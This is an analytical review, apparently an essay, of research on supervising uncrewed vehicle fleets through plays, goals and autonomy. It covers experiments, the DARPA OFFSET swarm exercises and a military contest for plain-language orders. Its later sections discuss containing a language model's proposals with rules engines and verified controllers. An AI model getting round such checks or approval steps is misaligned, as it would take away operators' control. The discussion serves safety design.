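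Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether it would help to let people decide when to see the full explanation, since they might read a graph more carefully if they had chosen to look at it. The two experiments had 73 and 88 students and used a Recommender that was right 80 percent of the time. Participants asked for the full explanation on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. Many never asked for it, including 21 of the 88 students in the second experiment.

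Being able to choose the explanation did not make people more accurate. In the first experiment, they accepted 92 percent of correct proposals with the full explanation, 91 percent when they could choose, and 88 percent with the short one. In 50 missions with 40 correct proposals, the difference between 92 and 88 percent is one or two missions. No condition made participants better at rejecting wrong proposals. They rated their workload higher when they had to choose, but only in the first experiment.

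The full explanation did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones in either experiment, so people had less to gain from choosing when to see it. This makes the two experiments an imperfect test of choice. The second experiment came closer to the earlier positive results, but choice still did not help.

A possible reason is that people in the first experiment asked for the full explanation mainly on missions they had rated as difficult. They asked about as often whether a mistake would cost them a little money or a lot. But the Recommender could miss a factor on a mission that looked easy, and an operator would have to suspect that error already to know when to ask for the explanation meant to reveal it.

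Professional operators might choose better than students, but they would also have less time. The participants had at least 24 seconds for each decision and no other work. An IMPACT operator who spent 24 seconds studying each of 24 plays an hour would spend almost ten minutes of that hour on them. Showing a short set of reasons with every plan is probably a better default than hiding them behind a button, since it helps people approve good plans quickly. To help operators catch bad plans, a station could prompt them before the aircraft leaves to check one fact the planner cannot, such as whether there is haze over the flight line.

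## Plays compared with goal-setting and full autonomy

An IMPACT operator who calls the "air surveillance" play at the flight line chooses to watch it from the air. Under goal-level control, the operator would ask only that nobody reach the parked aircraft unnoticed. A fully autonomous system might decide for itself that the flight line needed guarding.

| | Play | Goal-level control | Full autonomy |
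|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the goal | Operator | Operator | Operator or automation |
| Who chooses the method | Operator | Automation | Automation |
| Who chooses vehicles and routes | Automation, within the operator's limits | Automation | Automation |
| Can a person review the plan first? | Usually | Usually | Usually not |

"Full autonomy" can mean that automation sets its own goals or that it acts without review, and a system can do one without the other. Software might propose new goals but wait for the operator to accept them. A drone that has lost its radio link might pursue the operator's goal by a method no one has checked. A play can also run without approval, under the authority settings Miller proposed, but the operator has still chosen what the vehicles will do.

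### When a play amounts to a goal

Suppose designers add a play called "protect the harbor". It has three methods: patrol the entrance, escort each arriving ship, or put boats across the channel. The operator picks the play and the harbor, and the planner picks the method.

"Protect the harbor" can be a play even if the automation chooses the method, since planners routinely choose methods at lower levels. Miller's distinction between plans and goals gives a better test. Suppose the boats patrol exactly as planned but an intruder gets through. The command is a play if the patrol still counts as complete, and a goal if the software has to try another method or report failure.

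Whether the software may use a method that no one listed also matters. *Designing by Degree* draws a similar distinction between two levels. In "play delegation", automation selects a predefined play that fits the operator's constraints, and the operator has some time to veto it. In "goal delegation", the next level, automation can also create new tasks. But if the operator doesn't pick the play, "play delegation" is already goal-level control, restricted to predefined plays.

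A limited menu still has some value. The harbor operator can learn the three methods and prepare for each, even without knowing which one the software will choose.

### What planners do better

Ten tasks can be divided among four vehicles in more than a million ways (4¹⁰), even before counting the order of the tasks. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) describe a planner that could produce a plan for a problem of this size in less than a second. They estimate that people take minutes or hours.

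The planner works as an auction. Each vehicle bids on tasks according to how much they would improve its own plan. Suppose a search near the harbor entrance would add 8 points to boat A's plan but only 3 to boat B's, because B would have to give up something else. A wins the search, and B bids on other tasks. The vehicles exchange bids until no two claim the same task. They run the auction among themselves, so they can carry on with the plan if they lose contact with the operator.

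Setting a goal can also protect the operator from choosing a bad method. In the flood example, an operator who had asked for a map of the water's edge might have gotten a better flight path than the one "follow route" provided.

Operators can also make a good schedule worse. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that some operators ignored the planner's prompts to consider new plans and forced rapid replanning instead, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

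Much of this supports automated assignment, though, which plays also provide. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested automated assignment with eight German Air Force pilots in a fighter simulator, each directing uncrewed combat aircraft. Pilots could give each aircraft its jobs separately or issue a "team task", which resembles a play, for a planner to divide among the aircraft. Team tasks were 9.5 seconds faster on average, and pilots used them in 81 percent of the situations that called for teamwork.

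The planner assigned 105 jobs this way, and pilots moved only nine of them to another aircraft. The planner had assigned all nine to the pilot's own jet. When a job needed only one aircraft, however, pilots usually chose the aircraft and the job's place in its schedule themselves.

The case for goals over plays therefore depends on whether automation chooses better methods, and its advantage there is less clear. A planner looks for the plan that scores best under a formula called an objective function. Clare, Cummings and colleagues note in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that this formula typically includes only the variables its designers identified, with fixed weights. If a harbor planner's formula includes intruders and fuel but not the ferry timetable, the planner may block the channel just as the ferry is due. Operators could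 correct some priorities by changing the weights, which is close to what Miller calls a policy, but they can't reweight a factor that isn't in the formula.

### What people added to the planner

Cummings, How and colleagues also measured how much a person could improve on their planner. Participants supervised two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft, which had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Participants decided which tasks belonged in the plan but never assigned a task to a particular vehicle. They also marked areas to search, identified targets and approved missile launches, and they could ask the planner what would happen if they added a task.

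Each of the 31 participants completed three ten-minute missions. A flashing button and a sound announced an improved plan about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The researchers had told participants to review the plans when prompted, but only nine did so consistently. These nine performed significantly better than the other 22, and the researchers analyzed only the results from the nine, who changed about 30 percent of the proposed plans.

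For comparison, one "perfectly obedient" operator ran 27 missions, accepting every plan immediately and never adding a search.

| Measure | Nine cooperative operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 |
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% |
| Time spent tracking targets | No detectable improvement |
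| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Operators helped most with search. To keep up with events, each vehicle planned its search only four waypoints ahead, so it could neglect distant areas. Operators could send vehicles there, or back to places worth a second look. They had less room to improve tracking, which mostly required fast, exact calculation, because the automation already kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time.

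Cummings and colleagues describe their interface as goal-based, but the result also supports plays. An operator who marked an area, gave it a priority and set a time window was doing nearly the same thing as calling a "search area" play. The obedient operator left all these choices to the automation. Because the nine operators also changed the schedule in other ways, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the searches they added.

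The nine operators searched significantly less ground when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds, while results at 45 and 120 seconds were similar. Overload probably doesn't explain the difference, because the operators were busy only 44 percent of the time on average, below the 70 percent at which earlier studies found that performance can drop.

The obedient operator's vehicles also searched more when prompts were further apart. Vehicles searched when they had no other task, and new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan, so slower replanning probably left more time for searching. Because the interval between prompts changed both how often the software interrupted people and how the vehicles spent their time, this experiment doesn't show that two minutes is the best interval.

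The selection of participants is a bigger problem. Comparing the best third of a group with a scripted operator shows what cooperative people can add, but not what a typical operator would add. The nine had no military experience and played more video games than average, which makes them an odd sample for a military system. The evidence that operators help and the finding by Cummings, Clare and Hart that some operators interfered with the planner both come from the same experiment with 31 people.

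### Predicting the outcome and answering for it

An operator who calls the play "patrol the entrance" knows roughly what the boats will do before seeing a plan and can tell the harbor master, whereas one who asks for a safe harbor has to wait for the plan to find out. Suppose the software, given that goal, puts boats across the channel, the operator approves the plan in a hurry, and a fishing boat hits one of them in the dark. It would be hard to say who was responsible, because the operator never thought of blocking the channel and the designers never decided to do it that night.

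*How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams*, a 2023 thesis from Radboud University, discusses "responsibility gaps", in which people may be unable to answer for a system if they lacked sufficient control over it or the information they needed to operate it. A play gives the operator more control and more information, at least about the choice of method.

A good preview weakens this argument, because someone who sets a goal can also inspect the plan. But that person has to understand an unfamiliar plan each time, while someone who calls a familiar play can compare the plan with what they expected. In experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, explanations did little to help people reject bad proposals, which suggests that approval alone is a weak safeguard.

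Heilemann and colleagues cite earlier simulator experiments with similar findings. In one, a pilot flew with four uncrewed aircraft that pursued the mission's objective on their own initiative, and had trouble understanding their complex behavior. But similar problems arose when aircraft divided a team task among themselves. Pilots had poorer situation awareness and less control, and complacency became a problem. A play can therefore also be hard to predict if it gives the vehicles too much freedom.

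The Radboud thesis directly compared delegating by individual tasks, by plays and by goals. People cooked with an AI teammate in a simulated two-dimensional kitchen. To illustrate, a task might be "chop the onion", a play "prepare a soup" and a goal "get table four fed". The experiment also impaired the teammate's abilities to different degrees. It measured performance, how much control people felt they had, how much they trusted the teammate, and how they assigned responsibility.

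Each form of delegation had strengths and weaknesses, and plays lacked some of the benefits of the two extremes. The thesis recommends studying which form suits which kind of failure, and possibly letting a system switch between them. A kitchen with one artificial teammate is a limited test for vehicle control because it leaves out assigning many vehicles, where planners have their clearest advantage.

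### Acting before the operator agrees

Automation can also gain independence without choosing a method or goal. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, studied 41 people who each worked with four simulated drones to find a safe route for a convoy. In every condition, the drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets. The conditions differed in who classified each target as friendly, enemy or neutral:

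- **Manual:** the person classified it.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a classification, and the person entered one.
- **Consent:** the drone selected a classification, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone recorded its classification immediately, and the person could change it afterward.

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
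| Rated workload, 0–100 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose an unsafe route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than the other two conditions on accuracy, workload and stress, and did not differ significantly from each other. But in the veto condition, people corrected the smallest share of the drones' wrong labels and found the fewest targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency and recommend consent for identifying targets. The route choices fit this pattern only loosely, and there were too few errors to conclude much from them.

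Advice barely reduced workload, even though the drones had already produced an answer. Participants complained that they still had to check each picture and enter the label. Consent required the same judgment but one less step, so some of its benefit may have come from a more convenient menu.

Rebensky and colleagues left out full autonomy because they expected people to keep supervising drones for the foreseeable future. The drones' error rates allow a rough estimate of how it would have performed. The drones missed 2 of 26 targets and mislabeled 2 of the 24 they found, so without human help they would have classified 22 correctly, or about 85 percent. If the scores in the table count all 26 targets, that is as good as manual classification, and giving a person a veto added only about one correct target per mission.

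### What pilots and naval experts preferred

Other studies asked people what they thought of a design without testing whether it improved results. Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) had 20 pilots try a playbook in a simulated airliner, where an autonomous system replaced the second pilot. The pilots preferred the playbook interface for working with the system.

In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (2023), Tokadlı and Dorneich report that the pilots saw themselves becoming supervisors and were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible. They didn't expect their workload to be much higher than with a human co-pilot. They used the playbook to see what the system was doing and why, but they preferred to fly with a person and wanted the system to take a larger part in decisions.

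This is only indirect evidence about fleets because each pilot had one aircraft. The pilots were also comparing the system with a human colleague, not with goal-level control. Their wish for a system that contributes to decisions could count against a strict playbook, since a good co-pilot sometimes suggests a different method.

In *Designing by Degree*, two naval experts tried two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats as a simulated threat became more urgent. In the first, automation proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the second, the operator set goals and automation carried out its preferred option, but the operator could intervene after it had started. Neither interface was better in every situation.

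The designers then combined both, and two more experts evaluated the result. The automation collects and interprets information, but the operator can inspect the underlying data. The automation also ranks possible actions and explains the ranking, and the operator can add others. It can carry out routine maneuvers on its own, such as keeping the boats apart, but needs approval for actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict.

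The experts preferred different levels of automation for different stages of a decision. This preference is sensible and fits Miller's proposal to vary authority within a play, but the evidence comes from four people and includes no measure of performance. The designers did not test the "play delegation" level between their two original interfaces, and they list confusion about who is in control as a likely drawback.

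The mode labeled "human-approved execution" is more concerning because it lets the boats act either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. An operator busy with another boat could therefore allow an escalation by not responding in time. In Miller's terms, the countdown gives the automation override authority.

### The missing autonomous condition

None of these experiments left vehicles to complete a mission alone. The obedient operator in the 2011 experiment comes closest, but a person still had to identify targets and approve missiles. Rebensky and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and others (2002) as including "fully autonomous" agents, but in their account people could override even the most automated setting.

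An experiment without a fully autonomous condition can show that people do better with plays than with goals, but not whether either improves on automation working alone. This condition is one of the easiest to run in a simulator because it needs no participants. The comparison is useful even in weapons research, where there are good reasons to assume that a person will stay in charge.

Researchers should also repeat the comparison as planners improve. The vehicles in the 2011 experiment planned only four waypoints ahead, on a Pentium 4 computer. A planner that searches much further ahead might find many of the targets that people found in 2011, and the 50 percent advantage could shrink. Operators would still have an advantage when they had information the planner lacked, such as where smugglers usually hide.

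## Tactics for large swarms and plays called in ordinary language

An operator who looked at each of 100 vehicles for ten seconds would need almost 17 minutes to check them all, and some small drones would run out of battery before their turn. With that many vehicles, the operator has to watch the group's work rather than follow each vehicle.

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET) tried this with real robots. It aimed to use up to 250 air and ground vehicles to support small infantry units in cities. From 2018 to 2021, two teams took their systems to mock towns on military training grounds. Raytheon BBN led the team behind one system, CCAST, and Northrop Grumman built the other, RISE.

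In both systems, operators mainly called tactics, such as surrounding a building or scanning an area from above. Chung (2021), OFFSET's manager, calls these tactics "plays" in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*. In the robot soccer software, a tactic was one robot's part in a play, but an OFFSET tactic can direct dozens of vehicles. SIFT, the company behind Playbook, built the CCAST interface. In *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) describe the interface's tactics as a narrower version of plays. The tactics drew on Playbook but did not follow it strictly.

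### Letting software pick the vehicles

A CCAST commander wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. To inspect the outside of a building, the commander could point at it and choose "Surveil". A program called the dispatcher then picked nearby drones, some with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. It matched drones to these roles only by where their cameras pointed, so the commander didn't need to know which models were available.

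The commander could also name particular vehicles by call sign or use a label that several vehicles shared. Naming vehicles gave more control but took longer.

Batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the software also automatically replaced drones that ran low on power during a tactic. Keeping ten drones around a building for an hour, for example, would take 40 flights if each drone could stay for 15 minutes. That means 30 replacements after the first ten drones, or an average of one every two minutes. An operator who had to arrange each replacement would have little time for anything else. People on the ground still changed the batteries by hand.

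The display showed all the vehicles working on one tactic as a single colored group, and a side panel listed the tactics in progress. The commander could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, equipment and planned route, but the tactic continued without this.

Walker and colleagues add that operators sometimes get better results by leaving a swarm alone, an effect called "neglect benevolence". Vehicles that have just received an order need time to spread out and settle, and a new order can set them back. The fan-out formula does not account for this benefit. The CCAST display therefore showed how far a tactic had progressed, such as whether the drones were still taking off, so the commander could judge when to step in.

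Most missions began with a plan made up of groups of tactics, which the team had prepared and tested in simulation. The commander released the groups by pressing virtual buttons, often one region at a time to reduce the risk of collisions. The commander had no practical way to change the plan during the mission and responded to new information by calling separate tactics. This is much less flexible than the Airfield Denial prototype, in which the mission leader could open any part of a plan and fill it in differently.

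### Drawing and linking tactics

RISE operators gave orders by drawing shapes on a map. They drew a circle to order an "overhead scan", for example, or an arrow pointing right to make a vehicle follow a route. The software recognized the shape, placed an icon at that spot, and applied the tactic to the nearest suitable area or route that the operator had drawn. Clicking the icon opened settings such as altitude and number of drones, which had default values.

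The software divided each tactic into jobs, and vehicles bid for them according to their distance, battery level and condition. In the auction that Cummings, How and colleagues tested, vehicles settled the bids among themselves, but in RISE a central program assigned the jobs. Central assignment reduced radio traffic and made it clearer which vehicles would take which jobs, but if the program failed or lost contact, the operator could no longer command the swarm.

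Operators could link tactics into a chain by drawing lines between their icons. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a chain used in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell. It began with three fixed-wing aircraft scanning the town. A minute later, quadcopters started three more scans, and a minute after that, ground vehicles set off for two areas in the north. The operator launched every available vehicle with nine tactics and 14 sketched areas, routes and points.

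RISE also showed the areas the swarm's cameras had covered, which is often more useful than showing each vehicle's position. Unseen areas were dark brown. They turned to full color when a camera covered them, then faded to magenta over 20 minutes as the information got old. An operator could spot a neglected street without working out which drone should have covered it.

By the end of the exercise, one person was directing 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That ratio counts only the person who gave the orders. A swarm commander decided what the swarm should do, a "health engineer" dealt with faults in individual vehicles, and another officer ran a field crew of eight or nine. The ground vehicles couldn't position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one person can order a large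 search, but it provides little evidence about harder missions that require close coordination.

### Adding a tactic without redesigning the interface

The RISE team kept inventing tactics and didn't want to rebuild the menus each time, so a developer adds a tactic by writing a short definition in Python. A definition for "watch doorways", for example, would give the tactic's name, a description, the shape that calls it, the kind of place it applies to, and settings such as the number of drones. The developer also writes the logic that turns the tactic into jobs, often by reusing existing tactics.

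When the interface connects, it receives the definition and builds the settings window from it. If it doesn't know the shape, it asks the user to draw an example. The gesture recognizer can be more than 90 percent accurate after one example. The developers say this arrangement cut the time to create a tactic from weeks to hours.

Operators still have to learn what the new tactic does. The RISE team could choose their own shapes but used the ones the engineers had picked, and sometimes had trouble remembering them. Knowing a tactic's limits is harder than remembering its shape. An operator who has never used "watch doorways" may not know whether the drones will follow someone who walks out, and the settings window may not show this. Designers can therefore add plays faster than operators can learn to rely on them. The RISE team used only 13 tactics at the final exercise, and the CCAST team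 cut its menu to the relevant tactics before each exercise.

### How hard the CCAST commanders worked

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two CCAST commanders at the same final exercise. Both were developers of the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week.

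The measurements cover twelve shifts, four of them entirely simulated. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, though some sensors failed on some days. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a workload estimate, usually between 0 and 100, and counted 60 or more as overload.

| Period | Estimates | Share in overload |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve shifts | 12,181 | 3.1% |
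| November 16, while visitors watched | 432 | 16.2% |
| November 16, after they left | 1,216 | 4.7% |
| November 17, noon to 2 p.m. | 1,250 | 6.1% |

(The paper gives 3.2 percent for all shifts, apparently because it divides the overload estimates by the normal ones rather than by the total.)

The commanders were in overload for about half an hour of the 17 hours measured, but much of that time came in bursts. On November 16, the team launched as many vehicles as possible in front of visitors, and many of them blocked each other's paths. A commander would normally wait for the vehicles to resolve the conflicts automatically, but this time the commander stepped in early with new tactics, and workload rose.

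The longest overload lasted four and a quarter minutes and came the next day, when the mobile network kept failing. The team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to give them orders that did not go through. Equipment trouble can evidently overload an operator even when the group is fairly small.

Both commanders reported that choosing vehicles themselves added to their workload. Some shifts mixed real and simulated drones, and the dispatcher could assign either kind. One commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew. A commander said that without automatic selection he or she was "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for the wider mission. These comments are the study's best evidence for letting software choose the members of a group, although they come from two people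 who helped build that software.

The workload estimates are less certain than their number suggests. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single large aircraft. That value stayed the same even when the commander had more to look at, which is a serious gap in a job that depends heavily on vision. Stress probably pushed other estimates too high by raising heart rate and breathing. At the start of the visitors' shift, the estimate was 54, but the commander's own ratings came to 32.

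On the day of the visit, the commander used 103 different vehicles over two hours, but some were simulated and they were not all active at once, which qualifies the number of robots in the paper's title. Adams and colleagues show that a highly trained person can run missions with a swarm of this size. They had no comparison group using another interface, so they can't show how much the tactics contributed.

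In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town between them. Neither could see the other's tactics until the orders had gone out, so they coordinated by talking. One felt that sharing the swarm lowered the workload, while the other felt that sharing raised it. Showing each commander the other's unfinished orders might have reduced the need to talk.

### Failures still need attention

At the OFFSET exercises, Walker and colleagues repeatedly saw failures of individual vehicles cause the operator considerable stress and demand a lot of attention. Swarm researchers often argue that losing a few vehicles hardly matters because others can take over. But even if the rest of the swarm kept working, someone had to find out what had gone wrong and whether the failed vehicle was a danger to anyone.

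Calling a tactic takes the same effort for any number of vehicles, but failures increase with the size of the swarm. If each vehicle needs help once every two hours and each problem takes 30 seconds to fix, an operator with four vehicles deals with one problem every half hour. With 100 vehicles, a problem comes up every 72 seconds, and fixing them takes about 42 percent of the operator's time.

Some failures also affect many vehicles at once. On November 17, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, drones of one older model began falling from the sky shortly after launch. The commander had to call back every drone of that model, but the display grouped vehicles by tactic. An interface for large swarms should also let the operator select vehicles by model, location or fault.

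The two teams handled smaller faults differently. CCAST vehicles first tried to get around an obstacle themselves, and the commander could order a "Nudge" if they stayed stuck. In RISE, the operator could pass the problem to the health engineer. This gave the operator more time for the mission, but another person still had to follow individual vehicles. Any claim that one operator can control 150 vehicles should therefore include who handles the faults.

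### What the military wants from plain language

Recent military programs aim to let people give such orders without learning menus or gestures. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for machines. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command.

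According to DroneDJ (2026), the competition had five phases, starting with software alone and ending with live demonstrations. TechRadar put the competition's length at six months. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) presented the contest as a sign that the military was looking beyond buying robots in bulk to the larger problem of commanding groups of them.

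Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* quotes the organizers as wanting plain-language orders that express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". In Miller's terms, a desired effect is a goal, constraints are things to avoid or include, and priorities are a policy. The list does not include plans, which are the kind of instruction a play gives. Read literally, it describes goal-level control, in which the operator has trouble predicting which method the software will choose. A company could still use plays to meet the request if its software matched each desired effect to a play and showed the operator the match.

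Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that the military also wants any service member to be able to give these orders. CCAST's commanders, by contrast, had years of experience with their own system. With plain language, people don't have to learn commands, but they still need to know what the vehicles can't do. Someone who asks a swarm to "check inside the embassy" may not know that the ground robots can't get through the door.

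### Calling, combining and inventing plays

A language model can do several different jobs in such an interface, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Job | What people can test beforehand | What the operator can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a play and fill in its settings | The whole play | How the vehicles will work, if the choice is right |
| Combine existing plays | The separate plays | Each part, but not always how they fit together |
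| Write a new plan | Little about this particular plan | Little before reading it |

Suppose an operator says, "Look for people around the warehouses by the river." A model that only calls plays might choose "Surveil" and mark three buildings. CCAST had about 40 tactics, and the mock town at Fort Campbell had about 45 buildings, so an order that pairs one tactic with one building has at most about 1,800 possible meanings. The model can still pick the wrong building, but the vehicles will then carry out a familiar tactic there. The operator can catch the mistake if the map highlights the three buildings before launch. Repeating the operator's sentence on the screen would not help, because the words would be the same whichever buildings the model had chosen.

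Combining plays creates less obvious errors. "Scan the roofs, then search the streets" could mean that the search should follow the scan whatever happens, or only if the scan succeeds. By default, a RISE chain cancels the later tactic if the earlier one fails. If a model translated the sentence into a simple chain, one failed roof scan could stop the whole search. For the search to go ahead either way, the chain would need a "not" and an "or", so that it continues if the scan succeeds or does not succeed. An operator may not notice they are missing, because both tactics appear in the right order. The display could show the question "Search the streets even if the roof scan fails?"

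When no play fits, a model can help by writing a new plan, as in the flood example, where a rescue crew wanted a drone to lead its boat. Planning software can check the plan's fuel use and keep it out of closed airspace. But the plan is untried, so the operator has no past experience to compare with what the drone does. Software also can't check most of the backplane's unwritten rules, such as not blowing water into an open boat. New plans therefore need closer review than familiar plays, even though people are most likely to ask for them when short of time.

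One compromise is to let the model draft new plays between missions. People could then test them in simulation, name them and add them to the playbook. RISE's way of adding tactics would suit this, because the model could write a tactic's definition and the interface would build its settings window. During a mission, the model would call only plays that operators had already practiced.

### Keeping the language model away from the final decision

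*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that strictly separates proposing an action from allowing it. Language models translate what a person wants into a structured internal language and help the person review evidence, but make no decisions with serious consequences. Other trained models propose actions. A rules engine checks each important action against fixed limits and can reject it. Tested software, such as a physics solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm, makes the final decision. The person sets the aims, approves the most important actions and can override the system.

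The idea resembles an older one in aerospace engineering, in which a complex controller may fly an aircraft only while a simpler, verified one monitors it. If the aircraft gets close to a safety limit, the simpler controller takes over. For a drone swarm, a language model could suggest routes while separate software rejects any route that brings two drones too close together.

Grosvenor and colleagues, who developed GURU at the company MSBAI, cite earlier work which found that language models are often unreliable when they plan alone and the plan has to be correct, and that they are most useful when other software checks their proposals. This supports the division of labor in general, but the evidence for GURU itself comes from its developers. They claim that it coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but say their strongest measurements are in fluid dynamics and space operations. The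 claim also doesn't show how many aircraft a person can supervise.

This kind of check can prevent a collision but miss a misinterpreted order. If the model selects the south warehouse when the operator meant the north one, the flight may still be safe, and the rules engine will allow it. The operator therefore still needs a preview that shows how the software interpreted the order.

### When speaking is the wrong way to give an order

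Speech also has a practical drawback in a busy command post. Both CCAST commanders said that talking with teammates added to their workload, partly because they had to turn their attention away from the virtual town and back again. A commander who gave orders by voice would have to use speech for both teammates and vehicles. The software would need a way to distinguish orders from conversation, perhaps a button pressed before each order. Recognition errors like those in IMPACT would add to these problems.

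Exact places are also hard to describe in words. CCAST commanders sometimes had to put a waypoint within two feet of an object, which they found painstaking even with a controller, and describing that point aloud would be harder still. RISE operators could outline an irregular search area with one stroke, but describing the same area might take several sentences. A better interface would let the operator say "search here, but leave two drones in reserve" while drawing the area on the map. The planner would get an exact boundary from the drawing, and the operator would not have to look through a menu for the reserve setting.
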